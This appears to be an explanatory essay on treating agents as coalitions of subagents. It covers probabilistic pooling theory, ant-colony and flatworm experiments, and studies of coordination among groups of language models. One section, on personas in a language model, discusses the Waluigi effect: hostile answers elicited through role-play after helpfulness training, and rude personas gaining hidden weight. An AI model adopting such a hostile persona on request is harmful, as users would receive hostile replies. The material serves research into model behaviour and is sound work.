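The critic who raised the problem of endless subdivision also doubts that capable agents need subagents at all. A basic chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to, without any negotiation. Even when an agent begins as a coalition, the critic expects its members to become mere components as they adapt to the whole. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with different jobs, but they work together so closely that people can easily mistake it for a single jellyfish.

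Ngo agrees that the difference would disappear for an agent that could plan almost perfectly. A strong chess program can ignore the usual rules of good play because it has calculated what will happen. An agent that can't calculate as well needs a part that can object to a clever plan because such plans usually fail, even if it can't find the mistake. This is a good reason to keep different ways of thinking within one agent, but it doesn't show that each needs its own goals. The critic thinks a better design could combine them without making them compete.

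Another commenter argues that a single agent could get the benefits of a coalition by choosing to listen to others. It would commit to using someone else's answer in a particular way before knowing the answer, and then keep the commitment. For example, a judge could decide to rule however three colleagues would rule after bargaining with one another, although none of them was part of her. The hypothesis about how bargainers would decide could still be true, and would then help predict her rulings. But an observer couldn't infer from those rulings that she was made of subagents, and her colleagues would have to trust her to keep listening.

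## Agents as probability distributions that can be combined

Ngo's coalitions combine a market, auctions and votes, so it is hard to prove much about them as a whole. He has also developed a simpler theory with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which they released in September 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In this theory, every agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a composite agent's distribution is calculated from those of its members. Parts and wholes are therefore the same type of object, as Kulveit requires.

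The theory treats goals as predictions, as active inference does. An agent that likes cats assigns a high probability to stroking one, and the theory models its behaviour as a random draw from its probability distribution. The welfare an agent gets from an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. Suppose Alice assigns a probability of 0.90 to having curry tonight, 0.07 to noodles and 0.03 to sushi. Curry is then worth ln 0.90 ≈ −0.11 to her, noodles −2.66 and sushi −3.51. The values are all negative, but only the differences between them matter.

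Lee, Kondor and Ngo chose the logarithm because of how language models learn. A language model gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a text. Training adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the one that actually comes next.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Combining several distributions into one is called pooling. There are two standard ways to do it, and both give each member a weight β, with the weights adding up to one:

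Linear pool: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

Logarithmic pool: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here P₁(o) is the probability that the first member gives to outcome o, and Z is the number that makes the pooled probabilities add up to one. The linear pool is a weighted average. The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean, which gives small probabilities much more influence. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives 0.5. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives about 0.03 and the linear pool gives 0.25.

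A linear pool is like a random ballot, because it gives the same probabilities as drawing one member by lot and following that member's distribution. The price in the prediction market was also a linear pool, weighted by the traders' wealth. A logarithmic pool is more like a committee whose members have vetoes, because the group gives an outcome zero probability if any member with a positive weight does.

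Lee, Kondor and Ngo combine the members' probability distributions with the logarithmic pool, which they derive from a weighted sum of utilities like Harsanyi's. The group's utility for an outcome is the weighted sum of its members' log probabilities. Exponentiating this utility and dividing by Z, so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the pool.

Both pools are also compromises that stay as close as possible to the members' distributions, but they measure closeness differently. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how badly one distribution predicts outcomes that really come from another:

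KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes of P(o) × ln(P(o)/Q(o))

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, and it usually differs from KL(Q‖P). *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) explains that the linear pool is the distribution P that minimises the weighted sum of KL(Pᵢ‖P) over the members, and the logarithmic pool is the one that minimises the weighted sum of KL(P‖Pᵢ).

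The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether forecasters update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose one forecaster gives three candidates chances of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. With equal weights, both the logarithmic and linear pools give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Then the forecasters learn that the third candidate has lost. If they update the pooled forecast, the first candidate's chance rises to 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67. If each forecaster updates first and they pool afterwards, the logarithmic pool again gives 0.67, but the linear pool gives 0.61. For the linear pool to give 0.67, the weights would have to change to 0.6 and 0.4, just as wealth moves between traders in a prediction market.

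*Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) reports a proof about rules that combine the members' probabilities for each outcome separately. Among these rules, only logarithmic pools whose weights add up to one give the same result for every kind of evidence, whether updating happens before or after pooling.

However, weights that add up to one can make a group too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, collect independent evidence, and each arrive at a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Because each has evidence the other lacks, their combined evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or about 0.94, but the logarithmic pool stays at 0.8. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that giving every forecaster a weight of one produces the correct answer in such cases.

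### When every member gains

A member's *welfare gap* measures whether it does better under the group's distribution than under its own:

welfare gap = average of ln Pᵢ under the pool − average of ln Pᵢ under Pᵢ

If the gap is positive, the member benefits from joining. Suppose Alice and Bob order dinner together, and so do Carol and Dan, with equal weights in each pair:

| | Curry | Noodles | Sushi |
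|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Bob | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| **Their logarithmic pool** | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Carol | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Dan | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| **Their logarithmic pool** | 0.505 | 0.247 | 0.247 |

Alice's average welfare rises from −0.3862 under her own distribution to −0.3806 under the pool, a gain of about 0.006, and Bob gains the same amount. Carol's average welfare falls from −1.0297 to −1.0463, a loss of about 0.017, and Dan loses the same amount.

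Pooling affects each of them in two ways. It evens out the probabilities of the two dishes they disagree about, which by itself makes Alice worse off because she prefers noodles to sushi. But it also makes the two dishes less likely overall, because the geometric mean of 0.07 and 0.03 is about 0.046, less than their average of 0.05. Most of the probability those dishes lose goes to curry, which Alice likes best.

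| Pair | Effect of evening out noodles and sushi | Effect of more curry | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | −0.017 | +0.023 | +0.006 |
| Carol and Dan | −0.020 | +0.004 | −0.017 |

Rounding makes the last row slightly off. The pairs differ mainly in how much they value the extra curry. Curry is worth about 3.0 more to Alice than the average of the other two dishes, but only about 0.7 more to Carol. Both members can therefore gain when they share a strong favourite, even if they disagree about everything else.

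Lee, Kondor and Ngo use this idea to prove that there are groups of any size in which everyone gains, provided there are at least three possible outcomes. In their construction, all the members strongly favour the same outcome. Each also has a private outcome that it considers unlikely and the others consider almost impossible. If Alice assigns probabilities of 0.899 to curry, 0.1 to noodles and 0.001 to sushi, and Bob has the last two swapped, the pool assigns about 0.98 to curry and each of them gains about 0.13. The construction works for any weights, as long as no member has all the weight and the private outcomes are unlikely enough.

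### Groups that cannot benefit everyone

With a linear pool, at least one member always loses unless all the members have the same distribution. If Alice and Bob used one, they would have curry with probability 0.90, noodles with probability 0.05, and sushi with probability 0.05. This makes noodles and sushi equally likely without making curry more likely, so Alice and Bob would each lose 0.017.

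The general proof adds up the members' gaps, using the pooling weights. Averaging ln P under a linear pool gives the same result as averaging it under each member's distribution and then taking the weighted average. One can therefore subtract ln P from every ln Pᵢ without changing the total, which leaves

weighted sum of gaps = −(weighted sum of KL(P‖Pᵢ) + weighted sum of KL(Pᵢ‖P))

KL divergences are never negative, so the total is below zero whenever the members differ, and at least one member must have a negative gap. The theorem covers members who follow their own distribution when the lottery picks them, whereas Ngo expects the lottery to make members bargain before they vote, so the theorem doesn't refute his case for random ballots in his coalitions.

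If there are only two possible outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails too. Suppose a member gives curry a probability of x and the only alternative 1 − x, and the pool gives curry a probability of p. The member's gap is then

(p − x) × ln(x/(1 − x))

The pooled probability always lies between the members' probabilities. If one member gives curry a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the pool gives it about 0.79. The less certain member gains 0.08 because its favourite, curry, becomes more likely, and the more certain member loses 0.25. If the members have different favourites and give curry 0.9 and 0.2, the pool gives it 0.6 and both lose.

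The welfare gap therefore depends on how an observer describes the outcomes. If the observer records only whether Alice and Bob have curry, each of them assigns 0.90 to curry and 0.10 to the alternative. Their pooled distribution then matches each of their own, so their gain of 0.006 disappears even though their dinners haven't changed.

More outcomes don't help if the members want very different things. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every member gain. Suppose three people each give a probability of 0.9 to a different dish and 0.05 to each of the other two. Each person gains only if the pool gives their favourite more than 0.9, which it can't do for two dishes at once. With equal weights, the pool gives each dish a probability of one third, and all three people lose. In the simulated gambling group, members with conflicting goals could also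 look from outside like one indifferent agent. According to the theory, any agent who joins such a group loses unless they are already indifferent between all the outcomes.

### Splitting a member into parts

A member of a group can itself be a group. Suppose a member's distribution is the logarithmic pool of its parts' distributions. If one replaces the member with those parts and divides its weight among them in proportion to their weights in that pool, the group's distribution stays the same, by the rules for exponents. As with adding up utilities, pooling a company's employees directly gives the same result as pooling each department first and then pooling the departments.

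Welfare doesn't carry over in the same way. Suppose Alice is herself a composite of two equally weighted parts:

| | Curry | Noodles | Sushi | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 | +0.006 |
| Her adventurous part | 0.841 | 0.131 | 0.028 | +0.096 |
| Her curry-loving part | 0.933 | 0.036 | 0.031 | −0.084 |

Alice gains from eating with Bob, but her curry-loving part loses, because curry is less likely under the group's distribution than under the part's own. Dividing Alice into more extreme parts can make such a loss arbitrarily large without changing Alice or the group. Lee, Kondor and Ngo compare this to a person who benefits from belonging to a productive group although the part of her that wants to sleep doesn't. Whether a group is good for all its members therefore depends on where one stops dividing it, and one can't tell from the group's behaviour where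 to stop.

The larger agent's behaviour also doesn't reveal which subagents it has. The theorem that an agent can be split in countless ways has a stronger version, in which an observer chooses some of the subagents in advance. If every agent gives every outcome some probability, the observer can always find other subagents that, pooled with the chosen ones, reproduce the larger agent. For example, someone convinced that a company contains a department that hates its customers could explain anything the company does by assuming there are other departments that cancel out that department's influence.

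Some of these decompositions don't meet the requirement that every part gains. Lee, Kondor and Ngo show that splitting an agent into parts almost identical to it usually fails this requirement. When the differences are small, the parts' weighted gains and losses nearly cancel out, so if some parts gain, others lose.

There is an exception when the parts disagree only about outcomes that the whole considers equally likely. The gains and losses are then too small for the approximation behind the theorem to determine their sign. For example, if one part gives the three dishes probabilities of 0.900, 0.051 and 0.049, and the other gives them 0.900, 0.049 and 0.051, both gain about 0.00001. So even with this requirement, one can sometimes divide an agent into two near-copies that nobody has a good reason to call separate subagents.

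### Personas in a language model

Logarithmic pooling suits language models because they usually score each possible next word and turn the scores into probabilities. If those scores are a weighted sum of the scores from several components, the model's distribution is a logarithmic pool of the components' distributions. Lee, Kondor and Ngo use this to study the *Waluigi effect*, named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. People have observed that after training has made a model more helpful, it can become easier to get hostile answers from it, for example through role-play.

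Suppose a model gives either a polite or a rude reply, and is a pool of three personas. The polite persona gives a polite reply with probability 0.9, the neutral one with 0.5 and the rude one with 0.1:

| | Weight of polite persona | Weight of neutral persona | Weight of rude persona | Chance of a polite reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 71% |
| After training, same behaviour | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 71% |
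| After training, politer behaviour | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% |

With equal weight, the polite and rude personas shift the model's behaviour equally far in opposite directions, and the neutral persona doesn't shift it. If training gives the polite persona more weight but the model's behaviour stays the same, the rude persona must gain the same amount of weight.

The general theorem compares how strongly each persona favours different replies. A persona is opposed to the polite one if its log probabilities tend to be lower for the replies where the polite persona's are higher. If the polite persona gains weight while the model's overall distribution hardly changes, either opposed personas must gain weight to offset this or other personas that favour politeness must lose weight.

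The second possibility weakens the conclusion that a rude persona must gain weight. If the model had another persona just as polite as the first, training could move weight from one to the other without changing the rude one's weight. Lee, Kondor and Ngo also state a simpler version in which only one persona is opposed and none of the others loses weight. Taken literally, that can't happen, because the weights add up to one, so if the polite and rude personas both gain weight, some other persona must lose it.

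The assumption that behaviour hardly changes matters even more. Lee, Kondor and Ngo defend it by pointing out that developers often penalise a model during training for moving too far from its original distribution, to preserve its abilities. They also prove that, after a small enough change, a group whose members all gained can still be divided into members who all gain. But the penalty only limits the total change, and the model can still become politer within that limit. In the last row of the table, it does so without strengthening the rude persona. The theorem therefore explains the Waluigi effect only where training moves weight between personas while barely changing the model's behaviour.

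They also argue that bringing out a hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce harmful replies more than strengthening the helpful persona can. The model's existing personas limit the directions in which training can change it, and bringing out a new persona adds a direction. If that direction affects the likelihood of harmful replies in a way the existing ones don't, the best small change can reduce them further. But the comparison starts after the hostile persona has been brought out, so it leaves out any harm or extra training involved in doing that. The result also holds only for small changes, and the paper doesn't test it on a real model.

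Lee, Kondor and Ngo warn against taking the word "persona" too literally. The components in their theorems need not be interpretable or correspond to a particular circuit in a trained model. If a model's distribution does divide into such components, the theorems constrain how the weights on those components can change. Finding out whether a model contains a hostile persona would require evidence from its internals.

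### Does a positive gap mean that a member benefits?

All these results depend on log probability being a good measure of welfare, which there is reason to doubt. An agent's average welfare by this measure is highest when its most likely outcome is certain to happen. If Alice always had curry, her average welfare would rise by about 0.28, roughly fifty times her gain from eating with Bob. But her distribution may mean that she likes curry nine days out of ten and something else on the tenth. Curry every day would then make her worse off, even though her measured welfare would rise.

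One can separate this reward for certainty from the rest of the welfare gap. Let H(P) be the *entropy* of a distribution, which is the average surprise of its outcomes and is high when the distribution is spread out. Lee, Kondor and Ngo show that

welfare gap = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

Alice gains 0.0140 from the fall in entropy and loses 0.0084 from the difference between her distribution and the group's, for a net gain of 0.0056. Since the KL divergence is never negative, a member can gain only if the group is more predictable than that member is alone. A member's gain therefore depends partly on how sharp the group's predictions are, whether or not the group does anything for its members.

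Alice doesn't need Bob to get this reward. If she raised her probability of curry from 0.900 to 0.908 and kept noodles and sushi in the same proportion, she would gain 0.021, nearly four times what she gains by pooling. Carol, who loses by eating with Dan, could gain 0.119 by squaring her probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one.

The choice of weights can increase or reduce these welfare gains, which come only from lowering the pool's entropy. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) discusses choosing weights to maximize entropy. That may suit forecasters who want to avoid false confidence, but it works against these gains.

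The measure makes more sense for agents that choose unreliably. If Alice always prefers curry but sometimes orders another dish by mistake, a group that orders curry more often serves her better. A majority vote among the simulated gamblers corrected their mistakes in much the same way. But we can't tell from a distribution alone whether Alice orders noodles by mistake or for variety. If she wants variety, a more natural measure of her welfare would be how closely the group's distribution matches hers, for example −KL(P‖Pᵢ). No group could then make her better off than her own distribution does, so none of the positive results would hold.

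The comparison with a member's own distribution also ignores that people often join groups to get things they can't get alone. It assumes that Alice would get curry 90 per cent of the time on her own. If the restaurant only delivers orders for two, she would get no curry without Bob, and eating with him could be well worth it even if his tastes made the welfare gap negative.

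## Experiments on whether a group chooses as one agent

The pooling theory predicts what a group will do based on its members. An experimenter can instead give the same choice to one member alone and to the whole group, and compare the results.

Experiments on groups can find at least three things. A group makes consistent choices if its preference between two options stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Its members coordinate if their actions fit together, as when one department gives up a shared van so another can use it. They have a shared goal if they all want the same result. A group can have one of these without the others. For example, drivers who all keep to the right coordinate even though they are going to different places.

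### Ants choosing a nest

A colony of 50 to 200 *Temnothorax* ants can live inside one nutshell. When their nest is badly damaged, scouts look for a new one and the colony moves there. In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) tested whether a worse third nest could change a colony's choice between two good ones.

Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes the design. Nest A was dark, as a nest with thick walls would be, but its large entrance would be hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but was bright. The experiment offered both nests to 26 colonies, and about half chose each. The researchers then added a decoy, such as a nest like B but even brighter. B is clearly better than this decoy, whereas A is darker than the decoy but has a larger entrance. An animal that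 compares the nests may therefore start to favour B, although neither A nor B has changed. Honeybees and hummingbirds make this kind of mistake when choosing between nectar sources.

The requirement that adding a decoy should not change the choice among the other options is often called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's condition has the same name, but it concerns how a group's ranking depends on its members' rankings.

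The decoys had no detectable effect on the colonies, which is evidence that colonies choose consistently. But 26 colonies are too few to rule out a small effect. If each colony chose once, chance alone could easily move an even split by up to 19 percentage points. Edwards and Pratt tested only whole colonies, so they couldn't tell whether the decoys would have swayed single ants.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave the same difficult choice to isolated ants and to intact colonies. The isolated ants switched their preference between two nests after encountering an unattractive decoy. The colonies kept the same preference with or without the decoy.

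A majority vote among such ants would not produce this result, because voting magnifies shared mistakes, even though it cancels out scattered ones, as it did among the simulated gamblers. If a decoy leaves each of 101 independent voters with a 45 per cent chance of picking the better option, the majority picks it only about 16 per cent of the time.

The researchers' explanation is that an ant in a colony usually knows only one of the nests, so it has nothing to compare it with. Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer (2010) report in *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* that a lone worker that sees all the options can make the whole decision, but makes more systematic errors than a colony does.

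### Comparing nests that no ant has compared

*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) used mathematical models and simulations to show that a simple rule is enough to make a colony prefer the better nest, even if the ants don't compare nests. Under this rule, each scout recruits other ants to a nest if its quality meets her threshold, and otherwise keeps searching.

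Suppose 60 of every 100 scouts would accept a good nest and 20 would accept a poor one. If equal numbers find each nest, the good one gets three times as many recruiters. At first, a recruiter leads nestmates to the site one at a time. Once enough ants have gathered there to form a quorum, they start carrying the rest of the colony, which is much faster. The good nest will usually reach its quorum first. A decoy would have little effect on this, because most scouts that found it would reject it and go on to find one of the other nests.

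Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found thresholds of this kind in another species, *Myrmica kotokui*. Its colonies preferred the better of two options. The workers' thresholds varied, so more workers accepted the better option than the worse one. They think a brain could choose in the same way, since a neuron, like a worker, either responds or doesn't.

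A more direct test is to stop individual ants from comparing nests. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) did this in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, using radio tags and automated doors to keep any ant that had visited one nest from entering the other. The colonies still chose the good nest over the poor one, so their preference can't have come from a few ants that had seen both.

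Decision time is another clue. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports that single ants take longer to move when two nests are similar than when they are different, while colonies take less time. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) tests two models that could explain this difference. In the Tug of War model, the chooser compares the options directly, so choosing between two takes longer than accepting one. The other model does not involve direct comparison.

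A colony's choice may be more like a race between nests to reach a quorum. Suppose a good nest is equally likely to reach its quorum after one hour or three. One good nest alone then takes two hours on average. With two good nests, the faster one takes three hours only if both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 hours.

Colonies also handle large numbers of options better than isolated ants do. When researchers offered four good and four poor nests instead of one of each, isolated ants became much worse at picking a good nest, but colonies did not. An isolated ant visits many of the nests before deciding, whereas each ant in a colony visits only a few.

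These experiments are good evidence that colonies choose consistently and their members coordinate well enough to move together. They don't test whether the ants share a goal. The ants have a common interest in a safe nest, but an ant following a threshold rule would behave the same way whatever it wanted, even if it wanted nothing.

### When the group does no better

*Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) compared how well colonies and single ants chose the better of two nests. Colonies did better when the difference was hard to detect, but single ants did better when it was easy.

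An ant that visits both nests will rarely misjudge them if they differ greatly in quality, so it has little to gain from other ants' assessments. A colony may still choose the poor nest if the first few scouts happen to accept it, because their recruits bring more recruits. *Psychology of a superorganism* (Sasaki, 2013) attributes such failures to positive feedback, which can lock a group into the worse option.

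*Decision Rules and Group Rationality* (Curşeu, Jansen and Chappin, 2013) found that groups of people, on average, did no better than their best member. Groups that decided collaboratively came closer to that member's level than groups that used a consultative rule. This is a stricter test than the one in the ant experiments, because a group can do much better than a typical member and still fall short of its best one.

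Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, used a mathematical model to work out when feedback makes a group's choices inconsistent. In the model, support for each option grows as more members commit to it and decays at a constant rate. The outcome depends most on how sharply support grows. Suppose 30 ants support one nest and 20 support another. If new recruits join in proportion to these numbers, the first nest gets 60 per cent of them and its share stays the same. If they join in proportion to the squares of these numbers, the first nest gets 900/(900 + 400), or about 69 per cent, and its lead keeps growing.

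With this sharper feedback, the group can settle on any of several options, depending on which one gets an early lead. With weak feedback, members can spread almost evenly across the options. In one case with three options, only 36 per cent end up at the best one, with 32 per cent at each of the others. Nicolis and colleagues show that the best feedback strength lies in between and rises with the number of options. A group whose feedback suits a choice among four options can therefore do worse with only two, although the choice looks easier. Adding or removing an option in an experiment will then shift the group's preferences.

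The slime mould *Physarum*, which finds food by growing a network of tubes, does change its preferences when researchers add more options. Nicolis and colleagues attribute this to strong feedback, because the tubes build up quickly and persist when conditions change. Ants that lead one another to a nest provide much weaker feedback. This explanation fits both species, but it comes from a model, not from an experiment that varied the strength of feedback. If it is right, consistent choice depends on how a group's members influence one another and isn't a general advantage of groups over individuals. Nicolis and colleagues suggest that groups of neurons in a single brain may have the same weakness as the slime mould.

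### Cells and the size of their goals

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin defines an individual by its ability to pursue goals at a certain scale. A single cell might keep its own chemistry within safe limits. It senses only its immediate surroundings and has a little memory and some ability to anticipate events. A tissue, made of many cells, can respond to events much farther away, and its goals, as Levin describes them, can include the shape of a whole organ.

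Levin thinks that electrical signalling turns the smaller goals into larger ones. Channels called gap junctions connect many neighbouring cells and let signals pass directly between them. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he compares this connection to a partial fusion, because each cell gains access to information about what has happened to the others. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) calls such networks a "cognitive glue" and argues that the resulting goals belong to the whole, not to its parts.

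The process can also reverse when a cell loses its connections and no longer receives the signals that tied its behaviour to the organ. Levin argues that the cell's goals then shrink to its own survival and growth, and that it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. He interprets cancer this way, which suggests looking for treatments that reconnect cells as well as ones that kill them. But a biologist can also describe a tumour as cells whose controls on growth have failed, without mentioning goals.

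The most striking evidence for Levin's view comes from regeneration in flatworms. He and his colleagues cut pieces from the middle of the worms' bodies and briefly blocked the pieces' gap junctions. Such a piece normally grows a head at one end and a tail at the other, but some of the treated pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these two-headed worms in plain water, the middle pieces again grew two heads.

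The researchers observed that a brief change in signalling altered the shape that the tissue grew, and that the alteration lasted after the treatment ended. The claim that the tissue stores a target shape and works towards it is an interpretation. The worm's cells might simply have two stable arrangements, as a colony with strong feedback can settle on either of two nests, and the treatment might have moved them from one to the other. On the intentional stance this doesn't matter much, because "the tissue is trying to build two heads" correctly predicts what happens after the next cut. But that description adds little to the prediction that the tissue will do what it did last time. It would be more useful if it also predicted how the tissue would get around a new obstacle.

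The flatworm experiments are evidence of coordination over long distances. They don't show consistent choice in the sense used in the ant experiments, because nobody offered a single cell and a whole worm the same options. They also don't show that the cells share a goal. A cell could help build a head by responding to its neighbours, just as a scout can help choose a nest that it has never compared with another.

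### Groups of language models

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked how to tell a group that works as a unit from a mere collection of agents. In his main experiment, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played a guessing game. Each named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The players couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

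Players who all behave alike often fail. If the target is 103 and all ten players always name the same number, their total is a multiple of ten, so they may alternate between 100 and 110 forever. They can win if seven of them say 10 and three say 11. In earlier experiments, groups of people solved this game by developing different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, players received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

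He measured coordination with *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two players each toss a coin, and the group's result is whether the coins match. You learn nothing about the result from seeing one coin, but you gain one bit of information about it from seeing both. Information that the parts provide only together is called *synergy*, while *redundancy* is the same information provided by each part.

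One of Riedl's tests calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xₙ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

Here I is mutual information, Vₜ is the group's total error in round t, and X₁,ₜ is the first player's guess in that round, adjusted for the target. The score is positive if the group's present error predicts its next error better than the players' separate contributions do when added up. Suppose the two coins always match again after a match and always differ again after a mismatch. The present result then predicts the next one perfectly, while neither coin alone predicts anything about it, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If instead both coins always show the same face, which never changes, and that face is the result, then S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The score can therefore miss synergy in a group that also has a lot of redundancy.

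Riedl used two other information tests. One is for detecting synergy in pairs of players. The other measures how well three players' guesses together predict the group's next error, and whether they predict it better than the guesses of the best pair among them.

Players can seem to coordinate because they all react to the same feedback, or because all their guesses change gradually over time. Riedl therefore compared the real games with shuffled ones. In some, he exchanged guesses between players, which removed any stable roles. In others, he shifted each player's guesses in time, which kept the player's own pattern but broke its connection to the other players' guesses. He also removed time trends and corrected his estimates of mutual information, which tend to be too high when records are short.

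| | Rules only | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the group score S exceed zero? | Yes (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | Yes (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Do three players predict the next error? | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| Differences between players' roles | Least | More | Most |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. All three conditions show signs of synergy, but the players' guesses contain reliable information about where the group is heading only in the last condition. Even in that condition, a third player added almost no information beyond what the best pair provided. Riedl concludes that the players were aligning with the group's overall behaviour rather than forming complicated three-way arrangements.

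The evidence for synergy is weaker than the smallest p-values suggest. When Riedl tested the groups one at a time against shuffled data, only about 3.5 per cent had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. The result became highly significant only when he combined all the groups, so it reflects a slight tendency across many games and doesn't identify particular groups that clearly had synergy.

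The instruction to think about others also didn't significantly change how often groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). This makes sense in the guessing game, where players need to work toward the same goal without all making the same move. The instruction's estimated indirect benefit, through increased synergy, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

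Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, gave broadly similar results. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the group's total mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Some Qwen3 players got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own search with the group's confusing feedback, like Hi-Lo players who try to predict each other's predictions.

Riedl's experiment is evidence of coordination, but nobody tested whether the groups chose consistently, and the players had a shared goal only in the sense that the instructions gave them one. The experiment covers a single game, and Riedl didn't try to show that a group beats one model working alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses his results to argue that researchers should run tests like his before claiming that a group of models is more than the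 sum of its parts. It says the instruction to think about others moved the group from chaos to stability. That is a fair description of the three-player test, but more stable groups were not more successful.

### Several voices in one model

Some researchers look for a group inside a single model. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better because they simulate a conversation between different perspectives. For example, a model might suggest a solution in one passage and object to it in a later one. The researchers studied the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, using another language model to identify the distinct voices in it.

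The researchers trace the idea's long history in psychology to writers who described human thought as an inner conversation. People can also reduce some biases by imagining other points of view. But a voice in a text is not enough to show that there is a subagent. A novelist can write an argument between two characters without wanting what either of them wants, and a model trained on human debates may write objections because debates contain them. A judge that looks for voices may also split one continuous line of thought into several voices.

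The ant experiments suggest a stronger test. Researchers could try to isolate one voice in a model's reasoning, give it the same choices as the whole model, and check whether it keeps its preferences across different problems. If it did, they could remove it and see whether the model's choices changed as those preferences would predict. Identifying several voices doesn't show how their choices compare with the model's.
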